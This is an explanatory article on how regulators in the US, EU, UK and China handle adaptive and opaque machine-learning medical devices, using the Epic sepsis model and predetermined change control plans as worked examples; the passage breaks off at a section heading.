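# Adaptive and opaque algorithms in regulated medicine: change control, fairness testing and audit records

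## What adaptive algorithms are and how medicine regulates them

An adaptive algorithm is a machine-learning model whose behaviour changes after release, or during a clinical trial, because it learns from new data. Medical regulation developed around products that do not change. A regulator examines a pump or a tablet in one form, and the manufacturer then sells that form. This process works poorly for a model that keeps learning, and worse when the model is also a black box, meaning that nobody can trace how it produces an output from an input. Regulators have responded with plans that authorise changes in advance, tests for each update, comparisons between patient groups, and records from which someone can reconstruct a past decision.

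### Locked, adaptive and opaque models

A hospital might use a model to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every hour, the model takes in the patient's heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and laboratory results and calculates the probability that sepsis will develop. If the probability is above 20%, an alarm goes to a nurse. The developer trained the model on old patient records, and this training determined its parameters, the numbers that turn measurements into a probability.

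The model is locked if those parameters stay fixed until someone deliberately releases a new version. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a slightly different definition. In the glossary of its *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing paper for an advisory committee, a locked model is one that gives the same output whenever it receives the same input and does not change with use. The two definitions agree for the sepsis model, but they can differ for generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content), because a generative model may answer the same question differently on two occasions even when its parameters are fixed.

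A locked model can still get worse if the hospital starts admitting older patients, buys a new laboratory analyser or changes its rules on when to draw blood. This is called drift, a change over time in patients, data or practice that alters how well the model performs. The obvious remedy is to retrain the model on the hospital's recent records, either manually or automatically. Under manual updating, the developer's staff retrain the model (say, every quarter), test the result and release it as version 2. Under automatic updating, also known as continuous learning, software retrains the model overnight and starts using the new parameters without human involvement. A patient with identical readings might then score 18% on Monday and 22% on Tuesday, which would set off the alarm only on Tuesday.

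Definitions of "adaptive" vary. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), a paper on evaluating such devices, uses the word only for models that developers retrain in distinct stages and version over time, not for continually learning models that update with every new sample. By that definition the quarterly sepsis model is adaptive, although at any given moment it is also a locked model with a version number. Anyone counting adaptive devices has to decide whether to classify such models as adaptive or locked.

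"Black box" also has two senses. The sepsis model might be a neural network with millions of parameters, in which case even its developer cannot explain in clinical terms why one patient scored 22%. Or it might be a short formula that the company keeps secret. Disclosure solves only the second problem. A company may also show a regulator in confidence what it withholds from hospitals. A model can be opaque without changing, like a locked neural network, or change while remaining readable, like a published formula whose weights are refitted every night.

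### What a regulator checks

Regulators start their review with a product's intended use, which is what the people legally responsible for it mean it to do, as shown by their labelling, advertising and design choices. Intended use determines whether software is a medical device at all. US law broadly defines a device as a product for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease that does not work mainly by chemical action or metabolism, and it excludes some software. Intended use also limits how a device can later be changed. Healthcare Dive describes an FDA example close to the sepsis case, an intensive-care program that detects when a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer could get advance permission to retrain the program to give fewer false alarms. Predicting instability before onset would be a new function, so the manufacturer would have to send the FDA a new marketing submission,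 the file used to get a device authorised.

Regulators next assess whether the device is safe and effective for that use. For the sepsis model, the harms include missed cases and false alarms that lead to needless antibiotics or to nurses ignoring the alert. The depth of review depends on risk. As *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* sets out, the FDA sorts devices into classes I to III and has three main routes to market: 510(k) notification, De Novo classification and premarket approval. Most AI devices have taken the 510(k) route, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a briefing for the US Congress. That route is for moderate-risk products, and the applicant has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. So the FDA reviews most AI devices by comparing them with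 an older device, which may well be a locked one.

The last item is the manufacturer's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing, documenting and correcting the product. The FDA's current rule on this took effect on 2 February 2026 and incorporates the international standard ISO 13485, as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes. The rule is designed for discrete changes. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that a design change triggers re-verification after release, whereas a generative device may change continuously, or drift without any discrete modification. The sepsis model with nightly retraining raises the same difficulty. If each retraining counts as a design change, no quality department could process them all by hand, but if none does, retraining never triggers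 re-verification.

### Three settings with different rules

The sepsis model at the bedside is a device. A drug company could also use it in a trial, for instance to choose which patients to enrol in a study of a new sepsis treatment. The regulator's main concern would then be whether the trial's result is trustworthy given how the model selected participants. In a drug factory, a different model might use sensor readings from a fermentation tank to judge whether a batch is fit for release, and there the main concern is the quality of each batch.

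In the United States the FDA covers all three settings, through separate centres for devices and medicines. In the European Union, national governments designate organisations called notified bodies to certify all but the lowest-risk devices. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates medicines and the trial evidence behind them, but does not certify devices. National authorities permit trials and inspect factories. In the UK the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates both medicines and devices, although approved bodies, the British counterpart of notified bodies, do much of the device certification.

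| Setting | Law that binds | Texts that recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Device used in care | US: Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and the FDA's quality system rule. EU: Regulations 2017/745 and 2017/746, with the AI Act's high-risk duties from 2 August 2028. UK: Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | FDA guidance on advance change plans (final in December 2024, current version August 2025); joint machine-learning principles from the FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA |
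| Model inside a drug trial | US: the FDA's investigational-drug regulations. EU: Clinical Trials Regulation 536/2014 | FDA draft guidance of January 2025 on AI evidence for drug decisions; EMA reflection paper of September 2024 |
| Model in drug manufacturing | Good manufacturing practice rules on both sides of the Atlantic | An EU draft annex of July 2025, which would keep adaptive models out of critical steps |

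FDA guidance does not bind companies, which may take another approach if it satisfies the statute, though in practice few want to test this. ISO 13485 now has legal force in the United States because the FDA wrote it into a regulation, but standards on risk management or software development are not automatically law, even where they are useful.

Some regulators elsewhere are stricter about algorithms that keep learning in use. China's regulator does not allow this and requires a locked algorithm, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. It normally treats any change to the algorithm itself as major, which means a new submission. New training data also count as a major change if they produce a statistically significant difference in performance. On that wording, an improvement triggers review as well as a decline. *A decade of review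 in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* reports that Japan's regulator also tends to approve locked versions.

### What the FDA has authorised so far

In November 2024 Jessica Paulsen, an associate director for digital health at the FDA, told an advisory committee that the agency had not authorised any adaptive AI-enabled device. She presumably meant devices that keep learning in use, rather than every model that a manufacturer retrains. By the time Healthcare Dive reported her remark the following month, the FDA had already authorised predetermined change control plans, which permit listed changes in advance, for devices on all three routes to market.

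On that reading her statement probably still holds in December 2026. *AEGIS*, a paper on overseeing medical AI after release that uses figures from June 2026, describes marketed devices as generally locked after authorisation, with controlled validation for any later change, even one inside an authorised plan. This evidence is indirect, and the FDA's public records don't settle the question. The table in the agency's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* lists each device's date, company, clinical panel and product code, but not how its model updates. Entries in the 510(k) database show whether a device has a change plan, but not whether its updates are automatic, so an outsider looking for an exception would have to read the decision summaries one at a time. Change plans are also uncommon. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, a professional society's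 news report, counts 43 among the 794 AI devices that researchers identified as authorised between 2023 and 2025.

Counts of authorised AI devices vary by source and date. The Congressional Research Service gave about 1,450 in June 2026, and a government spokesperson gave more than 1,500 later that summer or autumn. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026), published on a personal site, gives the highest figure, over 1,600. The FDA calls its own list incomplete, since it finds devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in their public summaries and classifications.

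Sources conflict on whether any of these devices uses generative AI. The same spokesperson, Grace Davis Jamison of the Department of Health and Human Services, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised no devices that use it. Yet on 25 June 2026 a California company, UpDoc, announced clearance for what it describes as the first medical software with patient-facing large language models (the kind of model behind chatbots). The law firm McGuireWoods, in *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, took the announcement as proof of a workable route to market.

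The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025) database lists the clearance of UpDoc's product, dated 23 December 2025, and classifies the product as a drug dose calculator. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes software for adults with type 2 diabetes, who report blood glucose, meals and symptoms to a conversational agent by voice or text. The summary does not use the words "language model". A clinician sets the insulin type, the dose limits and the adjustment rule, and the software computes each instruction from those settings. Any later change under UpDoc's authorised plan must keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same readings always lead to the same dose.

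The FDA and UpDoc may both be right. The FDA's 2024 briefing paper called a device generative only where generative AI is integral to its output or functionality. If UpDoc's language model takes down readings in conversation while fixed rules calculate the insulin dose, the agency could reasonably leave the product out of its count. It could also be argued that the product belongs in the count, because conversation with the patient is a large part of what UpDoc sells. The FDA has said it will explore ways to tag devices that contain language models, and it encourages manufacturers to disclose them in their public summaries. For now, the public evidence that UpDoc's product contains one comes from the company.

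The FDA has not yet issued guidance specific to generative devices. On 18 August 2026, it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA states on its web page for the paper that the document is neither draft nor final guidance. The agency took comments until 19 October, and Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that it received hundreds.

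### The EU AI Act and the device regulations

A company selling the sepsis model in the EU must first satisfy the device regulations. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* finds no explicit provision in them for approving or monitoring an algorithm that keeps learning after release. Any significant change to the algorithm needs a new conformity assessment, the examination that leads to certification. The paper warns that manufacturers may respond by locking their models.

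The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, adds a second set of rules. An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the sectoral laws in Annex I, and that law requires a third party to assess the product. Annex I includes both device regulations. Most AI devices need assessment by a notified body, so most are automatically high-risk, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. Some class I devices, which manufacturers certify themselves, may not be. High-risk systems are subject to requirements on data governance, risk management, logging, human oversight, accuracy and monitoring after sale.

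Industry associations wanted a single regime, and the European Parliament proposed moving the device regulations to Section B of Annex I, where only a few of the Act's articles apply. The political agreement of 7 May 2026 rejected the move. The adopted text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moves only machinery to Section B. It is dated 8 July 2026 and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. Medical devices stay in Section A, subject to both the Act and the device regulations, with an extra year to prepare beyond the original date of 2 August 2027.

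| Date | What happens for medical devices |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation enters into force |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on meeting the AI Act and sectoral law together |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission acts limiting AI Act duties where sectoral law protects equally well |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin to apply |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities, including older ones |

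The high-risk duties apply to devices already on the market before 2 August 2028 only if their design changes significantly from that date on. Under a recital, a manufacturer that had one unit lawfully on sale in time can keep selling the same type and model without new certification as long as the design stays the same. The recital gives no threshold for "significant", so a manufacturer that retrains its sepsis model every quarter has to work out whether the first retraining after August 2028 ends the exemption, while a competitor that never updates can be confident of keeping it. This gives manufacturers a reason not to update their models, which is odd in a safety law because drift can make an unchanged model less accurate. The 2030 deadline limits the exemption for systems intended for public authorities, which may include some sold to public hospitals.

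The double regime may change. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the device regulations, COM(2025) 1023, that would make them the primary framework for medical AI and leave the AI Act a limited role. The revision was still a proposal in May 2026, when the law firm Taylor Wessing wrote that it expected the argument over duplicate duties to continue in discussions of the proposal.

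## Why an opaque, changing model is hard to approve

To approve a device, a regulator looks at how it performed on some patients and infers how it will perform on others. An adaptive or opaque model makes that inference less reliable. The manufacturer may have replaced the version the regulator reviewed. New patients may differ from the test patients in ways nobody thought to examine. And doctors who act on a model's warnings change the outcomes that its next version is trained on.

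### The version tested and the version in use

The Epic Sepsis Model shows how evidence about a model goes out of date. Epic Systems, an American company that sells hospital records software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Version 1 was a penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a risk.

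Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays (7%). The main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give 0.5. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not already given antibiotics in time.

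Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by picking up what doctors already suspect. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh's criticism was that Epic's definition mattered less to patients, not that its analysis was wrong. In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses and produce fewer false positives. That is true, but a higher threshold also misses more cases, and it cannot improve the AUROC, which covers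 all thresholds.

Those figures no longer apply to many hospitals. In 2022 Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model, which uses gradient-boosted trees (a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before). Each hospital can retrain it on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Version 2 reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, while version 1, running silently on the same patients, reached 0.65 to 0.84. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by version 2 had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for version 1. By August 2025, 731 hospitals in 95 organisations used version 2, but more than 100 organisations still ran version 1.

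The first large multicentre validation of version 2 came out more than three years after its release. It covered four different models, because each health system in the study had retrained version 2 locally. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Another hospital can use the study to see how such models perform elsewhere, but it still has to test its own model.

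Nightly retraining would make the problem much worse. Michigan contributed 1,345 sepsis cases over four months, or about 11 a day, so each version would be used on about 11 cases before being replaced. A sensitivity of 60% estimated from 11 cases has a margin of error of roughly 29 percentage points either way, which is too wide to tell a good version from a poor one by its results in use. The developer could test each version on stored records instead, but past patients may differ from current ones.

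### Patients whom nobody tested

An engineer can calculate from a pump's dimensions how it will behave at an untested flow rate, but nobody can predict how a large neural network will behave on untested inputs by inspecting its parameters. *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2019) lists three risks: covariate shift, in which the mix of patients changes; concept drift, in which the relationship between the readings and the outcome changes; and instability, in which the model gives very different outputs for nearly identical patients. Locking an algorithm prevents none of these, which is why Babic and colleagues thought the argument over locked and adaptive algorithms missed the central risks.

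COVID-19 patients were unlike any in the model's training data. Three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused Epic's sepsis alerts because nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* gives two possible explanations for such a surge: the model may have been misjudging an unfamiliar disease, or it may have been correctly flagging a hospital full of very sick people. The number of alerts does not show which explanation is right, and in either case nurses had more alerts than they could answer.

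Epic found in its own validation studies that version 2 of its sepsis model gives erratic scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, and it advises customers to disregard those scores. At Michigan, this affected 30% of sepsis cases. Researchers who compared hospitals after version 1 was already in use found that it did worse in those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. *Black box medicine and transparency* (Hall and Ordish, 2020) describes a neural network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that had learned to rely on a confounding factor, the hospital an image came from. Because pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others, that shortcut raises accuracy in tests at the same hospitals but fails elsewhere.

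*FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports the agency's view that generative AI may have too large a range of possible inputs and outputs for the usual approach of testing a representative sample. Manufacturers may also have little insight into a foundation model they license from another company.

### When a warning changes the training data

Suppose that each quarter 100 patients arrive with the same pattern of readings, and that 40 of them would develop sepsis without early treatment. The model learned from records that predate its use, so it gives these patients a risk of 40%. That exceeds the 20% threshold, so the nurse receives an alarm, and early antibiotics prevent 24 of the 40 cases. The hospital's records for the quarter show only the 16 remaining cases, not the 24 that early treatment prevented. If the developer retrains the model on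 that quarter alone, the new version gives such patients a risk of 16% and raises no alarm.

| Quarter | Risk given by the model | Alarm | Sepsis cases per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 16 |
| 2 | 16% | No | 40 |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 16 |

Retraining turns the alarm off whenever it has worked. Keeping the old records in the training data only delays this. If the original data held 100 such patients and the developer adds each new quarter's records, the estimated risk falls to 28%, 24%, 22%, 20.8% and then 20%, and the alarm stops after the fifth retraining.

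The same arithmetic misleads anyone who only monitors a locked model. Before the model went live, 40 of every 100 alarms would have been correct. Afterwards only 16 appear correct, even though the model and the patients haven't changed, because treatment prevented the predicted event in the other 24 cases and those alarms now look false. A hospital could therefore abandon a model because it was saving people. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) observe in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* that the models that lead to the most effective treatment may look the least accurate.

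The size of the effect in practice is uncertain because the best numbers come from simulations. In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) divided real intensive-care records into ten periods and retrained a mortality model after each one. In the mildest scenario, doctors prevented a death after 5% of the model's correct warnings. After one retraining, specificity (the share of survivors the model did not flag) fell from 0.44 to 0.27, with thresholds set for a sensitivity of 90%. The simulation also assumed that 1% of patients correctly rated as low-risk came to harm through neglect, so prevented deaths may not account for the whole drop. Marking the patients whose doctors had acted on a prediction, or removing them from the data, did not fully restore specificity.

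A locked model can still degrade other models trained on the same records. Vaid and colleagues also simulated a model for acute kidney injury and then trained a separate model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. When the first model's warnings worked half the time, 185 of those deaths no longer appeared in the data, and the second model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54.

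Feedback can also have the opposite effect and confirm a model's mistakes. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model gives a stem-cell transplant recipient with severe lung failure a 9% chance. Doctors withhold the machine from such patients, they die, and the retrained model puts the next such patient's chance at zero. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020), Adam, Chang and colleagues simulated this kind of loop on intensive-care data, assuming that a wrong prediction of death became a recorded death whenever clinicians trusted it. The false-positive rate started at 20% and rose with each update, but the AUROC hardly moved because the model still ranked patients in much the same order. A regulator who asked only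 for the AUROC would have missed this. The rise in false positives was greatest when each update used only the newest data, the method closest to continuous learning, and much smaller when clinicians were sceptical.

A randomised trial would break the loop, because wards without the model would show what happens when no warning arrives. But Balcarcel and colleagues note that such trials can take years, by which time the model may need retraining and retesting. Statisticians are looking for less demanding corrections, in papers such as *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024), which FDA staff helped write, and *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026).

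### Secret models and complex models

Version 1 of the Epic model was opaque mainly because Epic kept it proprietary. A statistician with the list of weights could have traced how it calculated every score. The inputs included antibiotic orders, which Wong and colleagues name as a possible cause of its poor results elsewhere. A hospital pharmacist seeing that list might have asked why a sepsis warning depended on treatment having already begun. Version 2 is harder to interpret, but Epic's customers can obtain full details of how the company developed it, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026).

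Cofone (2026), in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, treats the literacy gap as a separate obstacle. Patients and their lawyers may be unable to follow a model that any trained statistician could, and they need an expert rather than more disclosure. His main example is nH Predict, a tool that the US insurer UnitedHealth used to forecast how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. According to a lawsuit, about nine in ten of the refusals that patients appealed were overturned, but fewer than one in 500 patients appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so nine in ten is not the error rate for all refusals. The company could have disclosed both figures without revealing any code. In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over policies, training materials and records of its internal AI review board.

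Regulators can demand error rates, test designs and descriptions of the training data for any model, however complex or secret. After full disclosure, they still face the harder question of whether anyone needs to understand the model itself.

### The dispute over explanations

"Explanation" can mean a readable model, whose whole calculation a person can follow, like a points score on a card. It can also mean an after-the-fact account from a second program that approximates the black box. That program might slightly alter one patient's readings and record which changes move the score, or colour the regions of an X-ray that most influenced the output.

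Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that developers should build readable models for high-stakes decisions. Unless an explanation matches the black box perfectly, in which case it could replace the black box, it is wrong about some patients, and the doctor can't tell which. Rudin also denied that readability usually reduces accuracy when the data are well-prepared measurements such as laboratory results. Researchers caught an error in a well-known pneumonia model by reading its rules, which supports her case for readable models. The model rated patients with asthma as less likely to die because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care.

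The best reply to Rudin is that a less accurate model also harms patients, and readable models are sometimes less accurate. When Epic replaced a regression with boosted trees, the new model performed better at all four health systems and at every threshold. But Epic also addressed earlier problems with its method and added local retraining, so the change in model type may not explain all of the improvement. Vaid and colleagues found that boosted trees did better than a penalised linear model on the same records. Rudin could answer that a linear model is only one readable option and that a carefully built readable model might close the gap. For sepsis, I would want to see such a model compared with boosted trees on one hospital's data before accepting either position.

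*The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), by Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam, makes a different argument against after-the-fact explanations. A coloured patch on an X-ray shows where the network responded but not what it responded to, and a doctor who sees a plausible patch tends to assume that the reasoning was plausible too. *Beware Explanations From AI in Health Care* (2021), which shares its four authors with the *Regulatory Lockdown* paper, makes a similar case and calls the result a false sense of understanding. If the model is adaptive, an explanation of one version also may not hold for the next.

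Defenders of these tools can reply that an explanation can be useful even if it doesn't justify a decision. If the coloured patch lies over a marker in the corner of the film, the developer has learned what to test next. Hall and Ordish add that doctors are also partly black boxes, which we tolerate because we can question them, so we should want a comparable way to examine software. These replies make a good case for using explanations during development, but a much weaker one for relying on them when a doctor has to decide about one patient.

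The Carnegie Mellon philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that tested accuracy can be enough, even when no one can explain how a model works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and medicine has often gone wrong by trusting a convincing theory over a trial. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper seems to favor a similar approach. According to Eglovitch, the agency is considering benchmark tests followed by clinical confirmation for generative devices, partly inspired by how doctors earn their credentials.

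Aspirin is an imperfect comparison because a tablet is the same in every hospital and every year, while a model's accuracy depends on its version, where it is used and how the disease is defined. Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 encounters at one Massachusetts health system and obtained AUROCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85 under three standard definitions of sepsis. Under the definition that gave 0.89, the AUROC fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered the first lactate test, a common step when sepsis is suspected. London's argument works for a locked model that someone has tested locally against a sensible outcome, but it gives little support to a model that changes faster than anyone can test it.

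### The update problem

Babic and colleagues named the dilemma a regulator faces after finding a model safe and effective. It can authorise only the version it examined, or it can let the manufacturer sell a model that keeps learning. Requiring a new approval for every change makes patients wait for improvements, but if no change needs approval, they may receive a version that nobody outside the company has checked.

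Delaying updates to a model can measurably reduce its accuracy. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) covers a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed. When the model was trained on data from 2016 and 2017 and then frozen, it averaged an AUROC of 0.875 over the next six years. Retraining every six months raised the average to 0.893, and retraining every quarter gave 0.892. On those figures, updating more than twice a year brought no further benefit, and a reasonably quick regulator might be able to review two updates a year. But the frozen model deteriorated mainly between 2020 and 2022, and a hospital can't wait long for a review during a pandemic.

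Manufacturers have their own reasons to avoid requesting updates to a product. Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020) point out in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* that a request costs money and signals that the present version is deficient, which is awkward if the regulator then refuses or delays the update.

Approving updates without review carries risks that a developer's own tests may not reveal. Gerke and colleagues discuss a version of the FDA's intensive-care example in which the retrained program warns 15 minutes before a patient becomes unstable, with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate as before. Nurses might see an alarm, find a patient who looks well, and learn to ignore the next one, even though the update is an improvement on paper. A better average can also hide larger errors in one group of patients, and a series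 of updates that each make the program slightly worse can add up to a serious decline.

Retraining a model also doesn't reliably beat leaving it alone. In the simulation by Adam and colleagues, a model updated every year outperformed a frozen one when its predictions did not affect the recorded outcomes, but did worse than the frozen one when they did. A regulator therefore can't adopt a general rule of updating often or never updating without knowing how doctors respond to the model's output.

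Babic and colleagues wanted regulators to focus more on continuous monitoring than on plans written in advance for future changes. Monitoring would detect the effects of a pandemic that no one had planned for. But if an alert led to treatment that prevented sepsis, monitoring would count it as a false alarm unless someone corrected for the treatment. The FDA kept monitoring but relied mainly on advance plans to handle updates.

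## Approving changes before they are made

Before a device goes on sale, its manufacturer can write a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) that lists the changes it intends to make and how it will test each one. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and if it authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without seeking approval again. For the sepsis model, a plan might allow retraining every quarter to reduce false alarms, as long as each new version passes tests whose design the FDA has already reviewed.

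### The legal basis in section 515C

The FDA proposed such plans in a discussion paper in April 2019. Congress gave them an explicit basis in law on 29 December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Without a plan, a company that changes a device in a way that affects safety or effectiveness usually has to submit a supplement to the FDA if the device has premarket approval, or a new 510(k) if it was cleared that way. Section 515C removes this requirement when the change is consistent with an authorised plan and, as the Congressional Research Service notes, the device remains safe and effective. The FDA may also require the company to keep the labelling up to date with the changes, give notice if the device does not work as the plan intended, and meet performance requirements for each change.

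Jessica Paulsen pointed out in FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, that Section 515C covers all types of device. She stressed that plans are optional, so a company can still file a submission for each significant change. The FDA's detailed advice for AI devices is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), issued on 4 December 2024 and reissued in August 2025. Baumhardt found in *Small Change* (2025) that the permitted types of change were almost the same as in the draft of April 2023. The most noticeable difference was in the title, which now covers AI in general instead of machine learning alone.

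A plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a new submission. The manufacturer records smaller changes in its quality system, as it would for any device. Informal feedback from the FDA before a submission does not authorise a plan, because the agency must formally decide on the device and every change listed. If problems with the plan remain at the end of the review, the FDA may still authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan, though asking for too much may delay authorisation.

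Plans also complicate the comparison with an older device that the 510(k) route requires. If the older device has a plan, a company must compare its new product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. For example, if a company has improved its sepsis model three times under a plan, a competitor has to match only the original, even though hospitals now use a better version. The improved version can be used for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. This rule stops companies from comparing their products with versions the agency never reviewed, but it also means that some new devices are compared with an outdated standard.

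### The three parts of a plan

The FDA recommends that a plan consist of a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The protocol has four elements. The table shows how a manufacturer might fill in each part for the sepsis model. The entries are invented, and a real plan would need far more detail.

| Part | What it covers | Entry for the sepsis model |
|---|---|---|
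| Description of modifications | Each planned change and the performance it should reach | Retrain on recent records to reduce false alarms without losing more than a set amount of sensitivity |
| Protocol: data management | How the company collects, labels and separates data | Records from eight hospitals, two of which supply only test data |
| Protocol: retraining | Which parts of the model may change, and when | Weights only, every quarter or sooner if drift appears |
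| Protocol: performance evaluation | Study design, measures and pass marks | Compare the new version with the original and with the version now in use |
| Protocol: update procedures | Release, notice to users, monitoring and reversal | Staff release the update, send notes to hospitals and restore the old version if missed cases rise |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined | Fewer needless antibiotics, but a risk of missing patients who have had no blood count |

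The FDA wants a description of modifications to list a limited number of specific changes, each tied to a test in the protocol. "Improve the model with new data" would be too vague. The agency gives three kinds of change that may be suitable. A manufacturer can improve measured performance by retraining on the same type of input. It can also extend the inputs, for example to scanners of another make. It can sometimes adapt the device to a particular group within the population already covered, once it has enough data on that group.

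Under data management, the manufacturer explains where new records will come from and how it will keep the test data away from the model's developers. Reusing test data is risky even when nobody trains on them, because developers learn from each result and can gradually fit the model to the test. The FDA therefore asks how the manufacturer will prevent this, how it will replace old records with newer ones, and how it will determine each patient's true condition. How it determines the condition matters a great deal for sepsis, as Dutta and colleagues' comparison of definitions showed.

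The FDA's sample questions cover changes in clinical practice, missing data and historical inequalities in access to treatment, but none directly addresses the possibility that the model's own warnings have altered the outcomes in the new records. The manufacturer of a sepsis model could answer every question and still retrain the model on data in which successful alarms look like false ones. A careful reviewer could, however, raise the problem under the general heading of bias.

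The retraining element identifies which parts of the software may change. Refitting the weights of an existing network is a smaller change than adding layers, and the FDA wants a reason for each change of architecture. The manufacturer also states what will trigger retraining, such as a date, a set amount of new data or measured drift.

Performance evaluation sets the pass marks and statistical tests before anyone has seen the new version. The FDA recommends comparing each version with the original device as well as with the latest one. Comparing it with the original addresses a danger that Gerke and colleagues raised, that each update in a series could be only slightly worse than the one before. If an update fails and the company cannot resolve the failure, the company has to record the result and withhold the update. It may test again if an investigation traces the failure to something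 unrelated to the plan. The company conducts that investigation itself, which leaves it some room to explain away a bad result.

Update procedures cover the decision to release a version through to its possible withdrawal. The manufacturer describes how it will install the update, check its cybersecurity, revise the labelling and monitor results in use. The FDA also asks whether users can read the new labelling first or decline the update, and whether the company has criteria for restoring the previous version. A hospital that declines an update may run an older version than its neighbours, so the plan also has to explain what happens to existing users.

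The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. This quickly gets harder as changes are added, because three optional changes allow eight versions of a device, counting the original, and ten allow 1,024. A change in the blood analyser and a retraining on younger patients might each pass alone but cause errors in combination. The FDA recommends keeping the list of changes short so that review is efficient, and the number of combinations is another good reason to do so.

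After authorisation, the manufacturer keeps most of this evidence in its own quality records. It must still produce the test results that it would otherwise have sent to the FDA. If it later files a submission for some other change, it summarises the updates already made, but the FDA does not intend to review again whether they were adequate. The scheme is designed to save time, but it also allows an update to reach patients without anyone outside the company seeing its test results, unless an inspector asks for them.

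### Automatic updates, local versions and frequency

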